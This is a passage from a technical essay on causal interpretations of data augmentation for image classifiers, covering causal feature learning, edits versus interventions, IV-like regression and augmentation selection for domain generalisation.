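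If images in the same observational class have the same effect, testing one image from each class is enough. There are 2^100 black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, about 10^30, but four experiments, one per class, would be enough to find the effect of every image. One can then label each image in the dataset with the effect measured for its class and train a network on those labels. The experiments are still necessary because one can't tell from observational data which classes to merge. The same four classes would also be compatible with the vertical bar being the cause and the horizontal bar the clue.

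Jiji Zhang found an error in the first version of the theorem. Chalupka's doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), corrects the theorem using a third partition, the confounding partition, which groups images that are equally probable under every state of the hidden causes. Among all probability distributions that share a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, those whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational one form a set of measure zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area.

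The proof takes two images, i1 and i2, that have different effects and determines when they predict T equally well, which means P(T | I = i1) = P(T | I = i2). Clearing the denominators gives a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the hidden states. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one choice of probabilities for which the equation is false. The result extends to all pairs of images because there are finitely many pairs, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero.

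As an illustrative exception, suppose that T has a base probability of 0.1, and that H1 and a horizontal bar each add 0.4. T then has a probability of 0.5 when we observe an image with only a vertical bar or an image with only a horizontal bar, so the two images are in the same observational class. But if an experimenter sets the image directly, the probability of T is 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Testing one image and assuming the same effect for the other would therefore give the wrong answer.

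Changing one of the 0.4s to 0.41 restores the theorem's pattern, which is why the exceptions have measure zero. But in practice, telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes tens of thousands of observations of each kind of image. Chalupka argues that if nature contains macro-variables, images within a class have equal effects for a reason, while a match between images with different effects would be a coincidence. That is plausible, but with limited data a near-coincidence causes the same problem as an exact one.

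The classes can also be too small to help. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extend the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins. They warn that if every detailed state has a different effect, each state forms its own class. Each state would then need its own experiment, so grouping would not reduce the number of experiments. They suggest looking for classes whose members have approximately equal effects, which seems a more realistic goal for photographs.

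None of this would flag the colour of the red and green digits if an annotator labels each digit after looking at it. A red 7 gets the label 7 whether the writer made it red or someone recoloured it afterwards. The observational and causal partitions are then the same, with one class for 1s and one for 7s, so colour is not a spurious correlate in the sense that S is. Chalupka and colleagues make the same point about MNIST and other standard vision datasets, which they regard as already causal because people assigned the labels in an experimental setting. A classifier that relies on ink colour has learned the wrong rule from an unbalanced sample. By contrast, someone who predicts T from the vertical bar is correctly using information about H1, and will go wrong only when somebody edits the images.

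### When an edit matches a change in the world

Let Z be the factor of interest, with current value z, and let W stand for everything else that affects the image or the behaviour, including noise. In general,

X := g(Z, W)

T := t(X, Z, W)

The Z in the second line covers any influence of the factor on T that bypasses the image. For now, suppose that Z doesn't affect anything in W. The intervention do(Z = z′) then gives

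image: g(z′, W)

behaviour: t(g(z′, W), z′, W)

An edit e of the finished image gives

image: e(g(z, W))

behaviour: t(e(g(z, W)), z, W)

The two images are equal if e(g(z, W)) = g(z′, W), a condition called intervention-augmentation equivariance, so the edit must reproduce every visible effect of changing the factor. The two behaviours then differ only in the factor value passed directly to t, which is z for the edit and z′ for the intervention. This difference has no effect if t ignores that argument, meaning that the factor affects T only through the image. When both conditions hold, the edit and the intervention agree for each example, not just on average. If Z affects other factors in W, the edit must reproduce their visible changes too, and those factors must not carry Z's influence to T except through the image.

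For the bars, H2 satisfies the second condition and H1 doesn't. An image with no bars comes from a world where H1 and H2 are both off. In that case, painting in a horizontal bar raises the probability of T from 0 to 2/3, and so does switching on H2. Painting in a vertical bar leaves the probability at 0, but switching on H1 raises it to 1/3.

Even a perfect edit to an image can match an intervention for one label and fail for another. Suppose T is whether it rains, and someone repaints the needle in a photograph of a barometer so that the photograph is identical to one taken at low pressure. The edit doesn't change whether it rains, because air pressure affects the weather directly and not through photographs. But as Chalupka and colleagues point out, a barometer reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. If T is whether someone relying only on the photograph packs an umbrella, the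 edit has the same effect as a real drop in pressure.

A painted lesion can fail for the opposite reason. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses patients from a chest scan alone, so the disease affects the diagnosis only through the image. Someone then pastes a tumour onto a healthy patient's scan. A real tumour might also have enlarged the lymph nodes, blocked an airway so that part of the lung collapsed, or caused fluid to build up around the lung. The edited scan shows none of these signs, so the radiologist may reach a different diagnosis than for a patient who had the disease. A classifier trained on many such scans may learn to look for the pasted patch and disregard the other signs.

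If the label comes from a biopsy instead, the edit fails on both counts, and whoever adds the scan to the training set has to choose its label. The patient is healthy, so a biopsy would find no tumour, but labelling the scan "healthy" would teach the classifier to ignore tumours. The label "diseased" treats the scan as one from a world in which the patient had the disease. That is presumably what the person wanted, but the resulting training example is only as good as the edit.

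Someone who cares only about T can use a less faithful edit. The edited image only has to be in the same causal class as the real one, so a row with a one-pixel gap works as well as a row with no bar. Training a classifier requires a more faithful edit, because a network can learn from any visible difference, including marks left by the editing.

### Ambiguous manipulations

The derivation assumed that do(Z = z′) describes one definite change, which is often false for high-level variables. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a made-up population in which total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each is either low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

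A doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to medium in two ways. High HDL with low LDL leaves a 10% chance of heart disease, while low HDL with high LDL leaves an 80% chance. The rate in the whole population is about 48%, so the same instruction can greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would produce a single figure without showing that the figure depended on which drug the researchers used. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range of possible effects or to answer "can't tell".

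Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a 30% chance of heart disease, so the method doesn't matter for heart disease. It still matters for another disease, which depends only on HDL and has a probability of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low.

Augmentation instructions usually leave some details open. "Put the cow on a beach" could mean a beach at noon or at dusk, empty or full of people. If a classifier responds to backgrounds, the choice of beach is part of the intervention. The choice doesn't matter for a classifier that responds only to the cow, but there would be no need to change the backgrounds for that classifier.

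Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, describe an abstract invariance condition that rules out ambiguity by letting two detailed states count as the same high-level state only if they have the same downstream effects. They note that the condition is hard to verify and often false, particularly after a method has compressed the data. When it fails, they interpret the high-level intervention as a random choice among the detailed states that fit it, so a hard intervention on the high-level variable is a soft intervention on the detailed ones.

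For cholesterol, one natural choice is the mix found among people whose total is already medium. Most of them have high LDL, and the chance of heart disease comes to about 61%. In an image generator, the training data implicitly determines the mix. If the generator was trained on holiday photographs, most of its beaches will be sunny, so do(beach) will in effect mean a sunny beach.

The visual cause C avoids the problem by definition, because all images in a causal class have the same effect on T. But this holds only for that particular T, and Chalupka stresses that macro-variables are specific to a task. For example, changing a traffic light from red to green in a photograph doesn't change the correct label if the label is "contains a traffic light", but it does if the label is whether the driver should stop.

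## Transforming the image: what an intervention on X achieves

Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and AugMix all operate on finished images, so Reddy and colleagues classify them as interventions on X. A strict intervention on X would remove the arrow from shape to image, which a classifier needs. These four methods are weaker and leave that arrow in place, so its removal can't explain why they fail to separate shape from colour.

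### Strict and soft interventions on the image

A strict intervention do(X = x) replaces the image with a chosen one, whatever the factors are. A randomised version draws the replacement independently of the factors. With the 1,000 red and green digits, this would mean shuffling the scans while keeping the record of each writer's intended digit. Half of the examples labelled 7 would then show a 1, and a classifier could learn nothing from the shuffled data.

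Nobody augments data like this. The four methods compute their output from an existing image:

X := h(g(Z0, ..., Zn), R)

Here h is the image operation and R is its randomness, such as the position of the square that Cutout blanks. Every factor still appears on the right-hand side, so every arrow into the image remains, and R adds a new one. The intervention is therefore soft. It would be strict only if h's output did not depend on the old image, for example if h blanked all of it.

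Because R is independent of the factors, the new image can't contain more information about shape or colour than the old one did. But damage to an image removes shape information more easily than colour information. If Cutout blanks the top stroke of a green 7, the rest looks like a 1, but it is still green and still labelled 7. The colour rule therefore classifies this image correctly, while the shape rule gets it wrong.

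Mixup and CutMix fit the graph less well because each new image depends on two sets of factors. Both methods also mix the labels, so they change the label's equation as well as the image's.

A CutMix patch keeps the combination of shape and colours it had in the original image, as Reddy and colleagues also observe. For example, pasting a patch from a red 1 into a green 7 produces an image with a red piece of a 1 and a green piece of a 7. If CutMix draws its pairs at random from the 1,000 digits, both images have the usual colour in about 90% of pairs (0.95²). For those pairs, a classifier can estimate the mixed label from the amounts of red and green without recognising any digit.

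This observation is hard to reconcile with a missing arrow. If the image no longer depended on the factors, there would be no pairing of shape and colour to preserve. Reddy and colleagues attribute the weak results of CutMix and AugMix to the missing arrow, although AugMix beat ordinary training on two of their three digit datasets. The surviving correlation and the difficulty of learning from damaged and mixed pictures are a simpler explanation. Some pixel operations do isolate one factor, under a condition that *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) calls intervention-augmentation equivariance.

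### What the label's position changes

Even a strict intervention on the image can have very different consequences for a classifier, depending on where the label is in the graph. Suppose someone replaces a scan with a clear picture of a 7. The table gives the probability that the example's label is 7, assuming half of the original digits were 7s.

| Graph | How the label arises | Probability of label 7 |
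|---|---|---|
| Label → image | The writer decides on a digit and then writes it | 0.5 |
| Label ← shape → image | Someone labels the scene, and a camera records it | 0.5 |
| Image → label | An annotator looks at the picture and labels it | Close to 1 |

In the first two graphs the label isn't downstream of the image, so replacing the image can't change the label, and p(y | do(x)) = p(y). A classifier that learned this quantity would give every image the same answer. Reddy and colleagues use the second graph, so a strict do(X) would be useless for training in their model.

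In the third graph, p(y | do(x)) does depend on the image. Its formula is the same as the one Chalupka and colleagues give for the probability of a behaviour T under a visual manipulation, with the label in place of T. A robust classifier should learn this quantity. As Akbar and colleagues explain, the function that predicts best when images are assigned at random also has the smallest worst-case error over all ways of choosing images from the range that the training data cover. This guarantee covers changes in where images come from, but not changes in the annotators' instructions.

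Data can't always show which graph is right. In Colored MNIST, a standard benchmark distinct from the coloured digits of Reddy and colleagues, a classifier must tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A program flips each correct label with probability 25% to get the recorded label, then colours the digit blue if the recorded label is low and green if it is high. It swaps the two colours in 10% of cases in one part of the training data, 20% in another and 90% in the test data.

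In the usual account, the recorded label determines the colour and the colour affects the image, so the image can't affect the label. The probability of "high" under do(x) is therefore about 0.5 for every image. Akbar and colleagues redraw the graph as a loop in which the image determines the correct label, the correct label determines the recorded label, the recorded label determines the colour, and the colour changes the image. The loop settles within five steps because the correct label doesn't depend on colour. Their graph produces exactly the same distribution of images and recorded labels, but the probability of "high" under do(x) is 0.75 for a high digit and 0.25 for a low one, whatever the colour, so rounding the probability gives the correct class.

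In the part of the observed data with 10% exceptions, 96% of the green high digits are labeled "high", but only 25% of the blue high digits are. A classifier that learned these frequencies perfectly would label blue high digits "low".

### When augmented data equal interventional data

Akbar and colleagues analyse augmentation in a model where the image affects the label:

X := τ(Y, C, N_X)

Y := f(X) + ε(C) + N_Y

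The function τ stands for the whole process that produces the image, C is a hidden confounder, and N_X and N_Y are noise. The residual, ξ = ε(C) + N_Y, is the part of Y that doesn't come from the image. Ordinary training doesn't recover f, even with more data of the same kind, because the image carries information about C and therefore helps to predict the residual.

Let G be a random transformation, such as a rotation by a random angle. The notation do(τ := Gτ) means that G becomes the last step in producing the image, before the label arises. Augmentation applies the same transformation afterwards. In the first case an annotator sees the rotated photograph, and in the second the annotator labels the original, which a program then rotates. The resulting pairs of image and label are:

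augmented: (GX, f(X) + ξ)

intervened: (GX, f(GX) + ξ)

They are identical if f(GX) = f(X), which is the outcome invariance that the first section used to define a valid augmentation. Turning a 6 upside down violates this condition, because an annotator who saw the rotated image would write 9, while the augmented dataset would still contain the label 6. If the graph has a loop, the proof goes through it step by step. At each step the label is the same as it would be without the transformation, so the loop settles on the old label and the transformed image.

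Valid augmentation is therefore equivalent to an intervention on how images are generated, and it requires neither knowing the factors nor building a generator. But the intervention is soft, since a rotated or recoloured image still depends on C. How much it reduces the bias has to be determined separately.

### A small example

Let a model predict Y from two features, X1 and X2, where

Y := X1 + C + N_Y

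X2 := C + N_2

X1, C, N_Y and N_2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true rule is f(x) = x1. The second feature has no effect on Y but is correlated with it through C, much as ink colour is with the digit. Ordinary least-squares regression gives X1 the correct weight of 1, and gives X2 the weight

Cov(X2, Y) / Var(X2) = 1/2

Since f ignores X2, adding random noise to X2 is a valid augmentation. Noise of variance v leaves the feature's covariance with Y at 1 and raises its variance to 2 + v, so the weight becomes 1/(2 + v). The last two columns below give the model's mean squared error on new data without added noise, first with X2 related to C as before and then with X2 drawn independently.

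| Training data | Weight on X2 | Error, X2 as before | Error, X2 independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 2 | 0.25 | 1.625 | 2.125 |
| Noise of variance 8 | 0.1 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| X2 replaced by an independent draw | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No finite amount of noise reduces the weight to 0, because the noisy feature still depends on C. Replacing the feature with an independent draw removes this dependence at once, as a strict intervention would. The table also shows that a model that relies less on X2 makes larger errors as long as the old correlation holds, because X2 carries information about C.

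Adding noise to X1 would be a mistake. Noise of variance 1 would reduce X1's weight from the correct value of 1 to 1/2, because the labels would still depend on the values X1 had before the noise was added.

### When the bias falls

Akbar and colleagues measure bias by the causal excess risk, which is a model's error when someone assigns X independently, minus the error the true f would make. In the example, this risk is 0.5 without augmentation, 0.125 with noise of variance 2, and 0.02 with noise of variance 8.

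Their main theorem covers linear models with Gaussian variables and augmentations that add noise only in directions that f ignores. Such an augmentation never increases the causal excess risk. The reason is visible in the formulas for the weights, where Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the features and Σ_G that of the added noise:

ordinary regression: f + Σ_X⁻¹ E[Xξ]

with augmentation: f + (Σ_X + Σ_G)⁻¹ E[Xξ]

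The second term is the error in the weights. Augmentation enlarges the matrix, which shrinks this term, just as 1/2 shrank to 1/(2 + v).

The theorem also has a condition for a strict improvement, which Akbar and colleagues describe as perturbing spurious features. Formally, they require the noise to move the features in a direction that is correlated with the residual. This works in the example, but it can go wrong when the features are correlated with each other. Suppose instead that

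X1 := C + N_1

X2 := X1 + N_2

with Y as before. X2 is correlated with the confounder, but only through X1, so it adds nothing to what X1 reveals. Ordinary regression gives X2 a weight of 0 and X1 a weight of 1.5 instead of 1. Noise on X2 meets the theorem's condition and changes neither weight.

The last step of the proof replaces one matrix condition with another that isn't equivalent, but the earlier steps give the right condition. With h as the ordinary regression's weight vector, the risk strictly falls if and only if the noise changes (h − f)·X, the mistaken part of the regression's prediction. The claim that augmentation must move spurious features therefore holds if "spurious" refers to what the model wrongly uses. For example, jittering the colour of digits doesn't help a model that ignores colour, however strongly colour is correlated with the writer.

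No valid augmentation can correct the weight of 1.5 either, because the bias is in X1 and adding noise to X1 would change the true outcome. This method therefore cannot correct confounding that acts through the causal feature itself.

An augmentation that preserves the label therefore may not help. Akbar and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to target the spurious features, or applying every valid augmentation in the hope that some will target them. The second suggestion is reasonable in their linear setting, where a valid augmentation can't raise the causal excess risk. With real images, the main danger is that an augmentation may only seem to preserve the label.

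### Worst-case augmentation

To reduce the remaining bias, Akbar and colleagues borrow from a method that economists use against hidden confounders. An instrumental variable is a source of variation in X that is independent of the confounder and affects Y only through X. A lottery for school places can serve as an instrument for the effect of a school on its pupils' grades, because chance decides who wins. Averaging over everything except the instrument removes the confounder, and the true f satisfies

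E[Y | instrument] = E[f(X) | instrument]

The random transformation G resembles such a lottery, since the programmer draws it independently of everything else. But unlike a useful instrument, G carries no information about the outcome Y, because a valid augmentation doesn't change Y. The equation therefore has many solutions. Akbar and colleagues call G "IV-like" for this reason.

In the first version of the example, G is the noise on X2. The average of Y is 0 whatever the noise is, while the average prediction for a given G is the weight on X2 times G. The equation forces the weight on X2 to be exactly 0, which is correct, but allows any weight on X1. IV-like regression fills this gap by adding the ordinary prediction error as a penalty:

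IV-like risk = IV risk + α × ordinary risk

The IV risk is the average squared difference between Y and the average prediction for a given G, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weight on X1 is then 1, and the weight on X2 is

1 / (2 + v(1 + 1/α))

With noise of variance 2, plain augmentation gave 0.25. IV-like regression gives 0.17 if α = 1 and 0.04 if α = 0.1.

Akbar and colleagues prove that in the linear Gaussian case, IV-like regression minimises the error under the worst fixed shift within a certain range, whereas plain augmentation averages over random shifts. In the example, the range is all shifts g of X2 with g² ≤ (1 + 1/α)v. They also prove that the causal excess risk of IV-like regression is never higher than that of plain augmentation.

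The formula shows that IV-like regression gives the same weights as plain augmentation with 1 + 1/α times the noise variance. The paper's general formulas imply the same equivalence for any linear Gaussian model with unlimited data. In these cases, someone who can make the augmentation stronger could do that instead. IV-like regression could be more useful when the augmentation's strength has a natural limit, as with the angle of a rotation, or when data are scarce.

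### Simulations, a light sensor and coloured digits

In all their experiments, Akbar and colleagues kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so no improvement could come from extra examples.

The first experiment used simulated linear data with 32 features and 2,048 examples per run. Augmentation added noise in all 31 directions that don't affect the true rule's output. Ordinary regression got worse as the confounding grew stronger. Augmentation brought the estimates closer to the true rule, and IV-like regression brought them closer still. Using the instrumental-variable equation alone gave unstable and mostly poor results, as expected from an equation with many solutions. When α was varied from 0.00001 to 100,000, intermediate values worked best, although with unlimited data a smaller α is never worse. IV-like regression had little advantage over plain augmentation when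 the noise was very weak or very strong.

Choosing the 31 directions requires knowing the true rule, which nobody knows in practice. Akbar and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with about two thirds of the directions, chosen at random, and found the same pattern.

The second experiment used a physical device in which a laptop screen displayed images of 3 by 3 pixels, a webcam recorded them, and a light sensor in front of the screen produced a voltage. The task was to predict the voltage from the recorded image. A hidden variable confounded image and voltage by controlling two LEDs, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. The experimenters had recorded this variable, so Akbar and colleagues could estimate the true effect of the image and compare each model with it. They used 1,000 examples from each of 12 datasets.

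Their score is the model's causal excess risk divided by the sum of that risk and the risk of a constant prediction. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts the same voltage for every image scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 12 datasets. The IV-like row is for the version that chooses α by estimating the length of the true weight vector.

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Gaussian noise | All of them |
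|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Plain augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| IV-like regression | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Instrumental-variable equation alone | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |
| Constant prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Augmentation clearly helped, but the evidence for the IV-like method is weaker. In this version, it was slightly worse than plain augmentation for two of the four choices and had a sizeable lead only for Gaussian noise, although Akbar and colleagues write that it dominates plain augmentation. The lead for Gaussian noise, 0.068, is smaller than the standard errors of the two averages (0.090 and 0.076).

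No method averaged below 0.5, including the other techniques that Akbar and colleagues tried for comparison. Augmentation moved the models from much worse than a constant prediction to about as good as one. Results varied widely across the 12 datasets, since a standard error of 0.08 implies a standard deviation of almost 0.3. Augmentation must have worked well on some datasets and badly on others.

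Outcome invariance is also doubtful here. Shuffling the nine pixels leaves the total light unchanged, so the voltage should stay about the same if the sensor responds similarly to all parts of the screen. Adding random noise to the pixels changes the total light. This may be why shuffling worked better, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

The third experiment used Colored MNIST. A classifier that uses only colour matches the recorded label in 80% to 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while one that recognises the digits perfectly matches it in 75% of both sets. Ordinary training therefore favours colour. Akbar and colleagues augmented the images with small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Plain augmentation improved test accuracy substantially. IV-like regression with α chosen by cross-validation (testing on held-out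 training data) did best overall, with the strongest competing method close behind.

They write that these changes don't directly manipulate colour, which is odd, because hue is the main difference between blue and green. It would be more accurate to say that the changes are too small to turn one colour into the other. A slightly shifted blue is still recognisably blue, just as X2 with added noise still contained some information about C. The colour clue becomes less reliable but remains in the data.

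### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, designed to make a classifier fail. It can be read as a worst-case soft intervention on X, but some such changes also alter the correct label. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) uses a graph to distinguish valid perturbations from the rest. In this graph, the image has three kinds of causes: the label Y, manipulable causes M such as the position of a handwritten digit, and other causes such as writing style, which an attacker can't change. A valid perturbation is an intervention on M that leaves the other causes unchanged.

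The label causes the image in this graph, so a strict do(X) would make the image uninformative about the label. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by intervening on M, a direct cause of the image. Shifting a 7 to the left gives the image that the same 7 would have produced if it had been further left, and its label is still 7.

Common attacks don't fit this definition. The fast gradient sign method, for example, calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error on the correct label and changes every pixel slightly to increase that error. The perturbation therefore depends on the label and on the classifier under attack. Because of this, Zhang and colleagues don't consider such attacks guaranteed to be valid, since they may change the true class. An attacker with enough freedom to alter the image could turn a 7 into a 1, which would make "1" the correct answer.

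An attacker who sees each example is also stronger than the one in the theorem of Akbar and colleagues, who has to choose one shift for the whole dataset. In the first version of the small example, if a single shift of X2 by up to 0.89 applies to all examples, the best weight on X2 is about 0.36. If the attacker can choose a separate shift of up to 0.89 for each example after seeing Y, the best weight is exactly 0. The attacker can then push every prediction further from its outcome, so even a small weight on X2 adds more error than it removes. Random noise could never reduce the best weight to exactly 0. The attack doesn't change the true outcome here because it changes only X2, but a real attacker on pixels would have no such restriction.

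Training against one kind of perturbation may not protect against another. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on vertically shifted MNIST digits. Compared with networks trained on centred digits, these networks were more robust to vertical shifts but less robust to horizontal ones. Training on horizontal shifts had the opposite effect. Both augmentations preserve the label, so the guarantee for the linear setting, that a valid augmentation does no harm, doesn't extend to neural networks facing new kinds of change.

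## When a transformation of the image equals an intervention on a factor

Recolouring a scan of a red 7 to green can produce exactly the same image as writing the 7 with a green pen. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré work out when transforming an image is equivalent to intervening on a factor in this way, and use the result to choose augmentations automatically.

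Their setting is domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and then has to work on data from a new one. In their graph, a hidden confounder U affects both the domain D and the label Y, and each of these produces some of the factors in the image:

U → D → h_d → X

U → Y → h_y → X

In the paper's example, Y is the kind of animal, D is the landscape, and U is the country the photograph comes from. The factors h_y, such as the animal's shape, are causal, and the factors h_d, such as the colours of the landscape, are non-causal. The label Y produces h_y, so this arrow runs the opposite way from the one in Reddy and colleagues' graph. Swiss photographs are more likely than others to show cows and also more likely to show green pastures, so the colours predict the animal along the path h_d ← D ← U → Y.

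Moving a cow to a desert would intervene on D and remove U → D. Carrying sand to a pasture would intervene on h_d and remove D → h_d. Both have to happen before anyone takes the photograph, but changing the colours of finished photographs can sometimes produce the same data as carrying in the sand.

### The equivariance condition

Let f be the process that turns the factors into an image, so X := f(h_d, h_y). Ilse and colleagues call this process intervention-augmentation equivariant if every augmentation under consideration has a matching intervention on the non-causal factors:

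aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

This is the earlier condition for a single edit, except that both sides are now random, as with a rotation by a random angle, for example. The label is the same on both sides because h_d does not cause Y. The augmented image-label pairs therefore have the same distribution as pairs collected after intervening on h_d in the world.

Many augmentations are elements of a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations of a circle. Suppose that each element g acts on images and on the non-causal factors, but leaves the causal factors alone, so that g·h_y = h_y. Suppose also that transforming the factors and then generating the image gives the same result as generating the image and then transforming it. Then

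aug(X) = g·f(h_d, h_y) = f(g·h_d, g·h_y) = f(g·h_d, h_y)

and the last expression is the image after the intervention do(h_d) := g·h_d.

The new value g·h_d depends on the old one, so the intervention is generally soft and the arrow D → h_d may remain. The intervention becomes hard if the program draws g uniformly from a group that can map any value of h_d to any other, because the new value then has the same distribution whatever the old one was.

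### Hue rotation on the red and green digits

Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0° and green at 120°. Adding an angle φ to the hue of every pixel turns ink of hue θ into ink of hue θ + φ and leaves white paper white. If the pens differ only in hue, the result is the image that the same writer would have made with a pen of hue θ + φ, so the transformation has the same effect as an intervention on ink colour.

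If φ is uniform over the full circle, the hues of red and green digits both become uniformly distributed. Colour then no longer depends on the writer, which removes the arrow from writer to colour and reduces the mutual information between shape and colour from 0.714 bits to 0. Swapping red and green with probability 1/2 in each image has the same effect and gives an expected 250 digits of each kind. In both cases, the altered images have to replace the originals, because a mixture would keep part of the correlation.

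A smaller range of angles may remove none of the information about which pen the writer used. With shifts of less than 60° in either direction, the hues of originally red and originally green digits never overlap, so a classifier can still tell the pens apart. With shifts of up to 90°, a third of the images have a hue that either pen could have produced, but only shifts over the full circle remove the information completely.

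Coloured paper causes a different problem. If both writers use yellow paper, which has a hue of 60°, the rotation shifts ink and paper together. The two writers' inks therefore stay 60° from the paper's hue, on opposite sides. A classifier could learn this difference, because no rotation turns red on yellow into green on yellow. Rotating only the ink would solve the problem, but the program would have to identify which pixels are ink.

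Setting every image to the same colour would also cut the arrow. Ilse and colleagues expect this to be harder in general because the program must first estimate the current colours. As evidence, they cite a comparison on tissue images from nine laboratories, in which random colour changes worked better than normalising the colours. For ink on white paper, converting to greyscale is enough to cut the arrow if the inks are equally dark.

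### When orientation carries information about the label

The group derivation fails if the transformation changes a causal factor, as when rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Ilse and colleagues treat rotation as harmless for digits, which is true of most digits but not of 6 and 9.

Rotation can also reduce accuracy when the label stays correct. An upside-down horse is still a horse, but random rotations alone drastically reduced accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Ilse and colleagues' explanation is that animals and people are usually upright, which a classifier can use. Orientation then belongs to h_y. They conclude that "label-preserving" does not adequately describe what an augmentation should be.

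In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) propose two tests that can warn of such cases. The first trains a small network to tell original examples from randomly rotated ones. If all orientations are equally common in the original data, the network can't exceed 50% accuracy. For MNIST and rotations in steps of 90°, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random rotations are by 0° and change nothing. The network reached 86.9%, so almost all the digits have a recognisable upright position.

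The second test measures how well orientation alone predicts the label. On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 categories, orientation predicted the category with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. Training with random rotations reduced accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the first test detected a strong preferred orientation (98.3%), but orientation predicted almost nothing about the molecules' properties. Training with rotations mostly did no harm there and sometimes helped. For example, the error in predicting the dipole moment fell from 0.275 to 0.245 debye.

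A preferred orientation is therefore not enough to make rotation harmful. But the second test doesn't establish whether a model should use orientation to predict the label. A version of the test for ink colour would show that colour predicts the digit 95% of the time, yet colour is the factor one wants to randomise. The advice to avoid augmentation in such cases makes sense only if the correlation will still hold in new data.

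### Selecting augmentations by domain accuracy

Ilse and colleagues' algorithm, Select Data Augmentation, starts from ten candidates: changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips. It looks for the ones that best hide the domain:

1. Split the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
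2. For each candidate, train a classifier to predict the domain from the image, with that augmentation applied to the training images. Record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Average over five runs and select the candidate with the lowest domain accuracy, together with any others within its standard error.

The label classifier then trains with the selected augmentations. Ilse and colleagues tested the method on PACS and two versions of MNIST. In Rotated MNIST, the domains are digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and each domain serves once as the test domain. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label reverses in the test images.

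| Dataset | Selected augmentations | No augmentation | Selected | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Hue, translation | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The Colored MNIST result is close to 75%, the maximum when a quarter of the recorded labels are wrong. On Rotated MNIST, most of the gain came from the test angles at the ends of the range. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 96.1% at 0°, but only from 94.5% to 95.7% at 60°, where the training data already included angles on both sides.

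On two of the three datasets, using all ten augmentations was worse than using none. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy the features that the label causes.

In practice, an augmentation may alter only some of the non-causal factors, and it may alter causal ones too. Ilse and colleagues simulated this with five causal and five non-causal features. The two kinds were correlated in training but not in testing, and a linear regression had to predict the sum of the label's five components. Augmentation added uniform noise between −10 and 10 to some of the features. With noise on all five non-causal features and no causal ones, the regression did as well as one that used only the causal features. With noise on at least three non-causal features, it did better than ordinary regression, sometimes even when some causal features were noisy too. Augmenting only some of the non-causal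 features can therefore still help, but the threshold of three is specific to this simulation.

### What a low domain accuracy means

Domain accuracy falls whenever an augmentation removes information about the domain, whichever arrow that information came through. A low score therefore doesn't establish that the augmentation has weakened the arrow D → h_d, although Ilse and colleagues interpret it as a sign of this. A completely black image would have the lowest possible domain accuracy, and they limit the strength of each augmentation to avoid such cases.

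Cutting the right arrow may not even lower domain accuracy. The path X ← h_y ← Y ← U → D remains, so the causal factor still gives information about the domain. Suppose the writer is the domain for the red and green digits. The first writer wrote all the 1s and the second wrote all the 7s, so a classifier could still identify the writer from shape 100% of the time after colour was perfectly randomised. An augmentation that destroyed shape but kept colour would reduce domain accuracy to 95%, so the algorithm would select that one instead.

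Ilse and colleagues prove in their appendix that if label frequencies differ between domains, a representation with no information about the domain can't predict the label well in every domain.

The published domain accuracies give mixed support to the method. On Rotated MNIST, rotation was the clear choice, with a domain accuracy of 64.7% compared with at least 88.8% for every other candidate. In a separate test with three training domains, domain accuracy fell steadily as the range of rotations widened, from 92.6% at up to 15° in either direction to 51.7% for the full circle. Guessing would give 33%, and recognising the digit alone would give about 39%, because the number of examples of each digit varied between domains.

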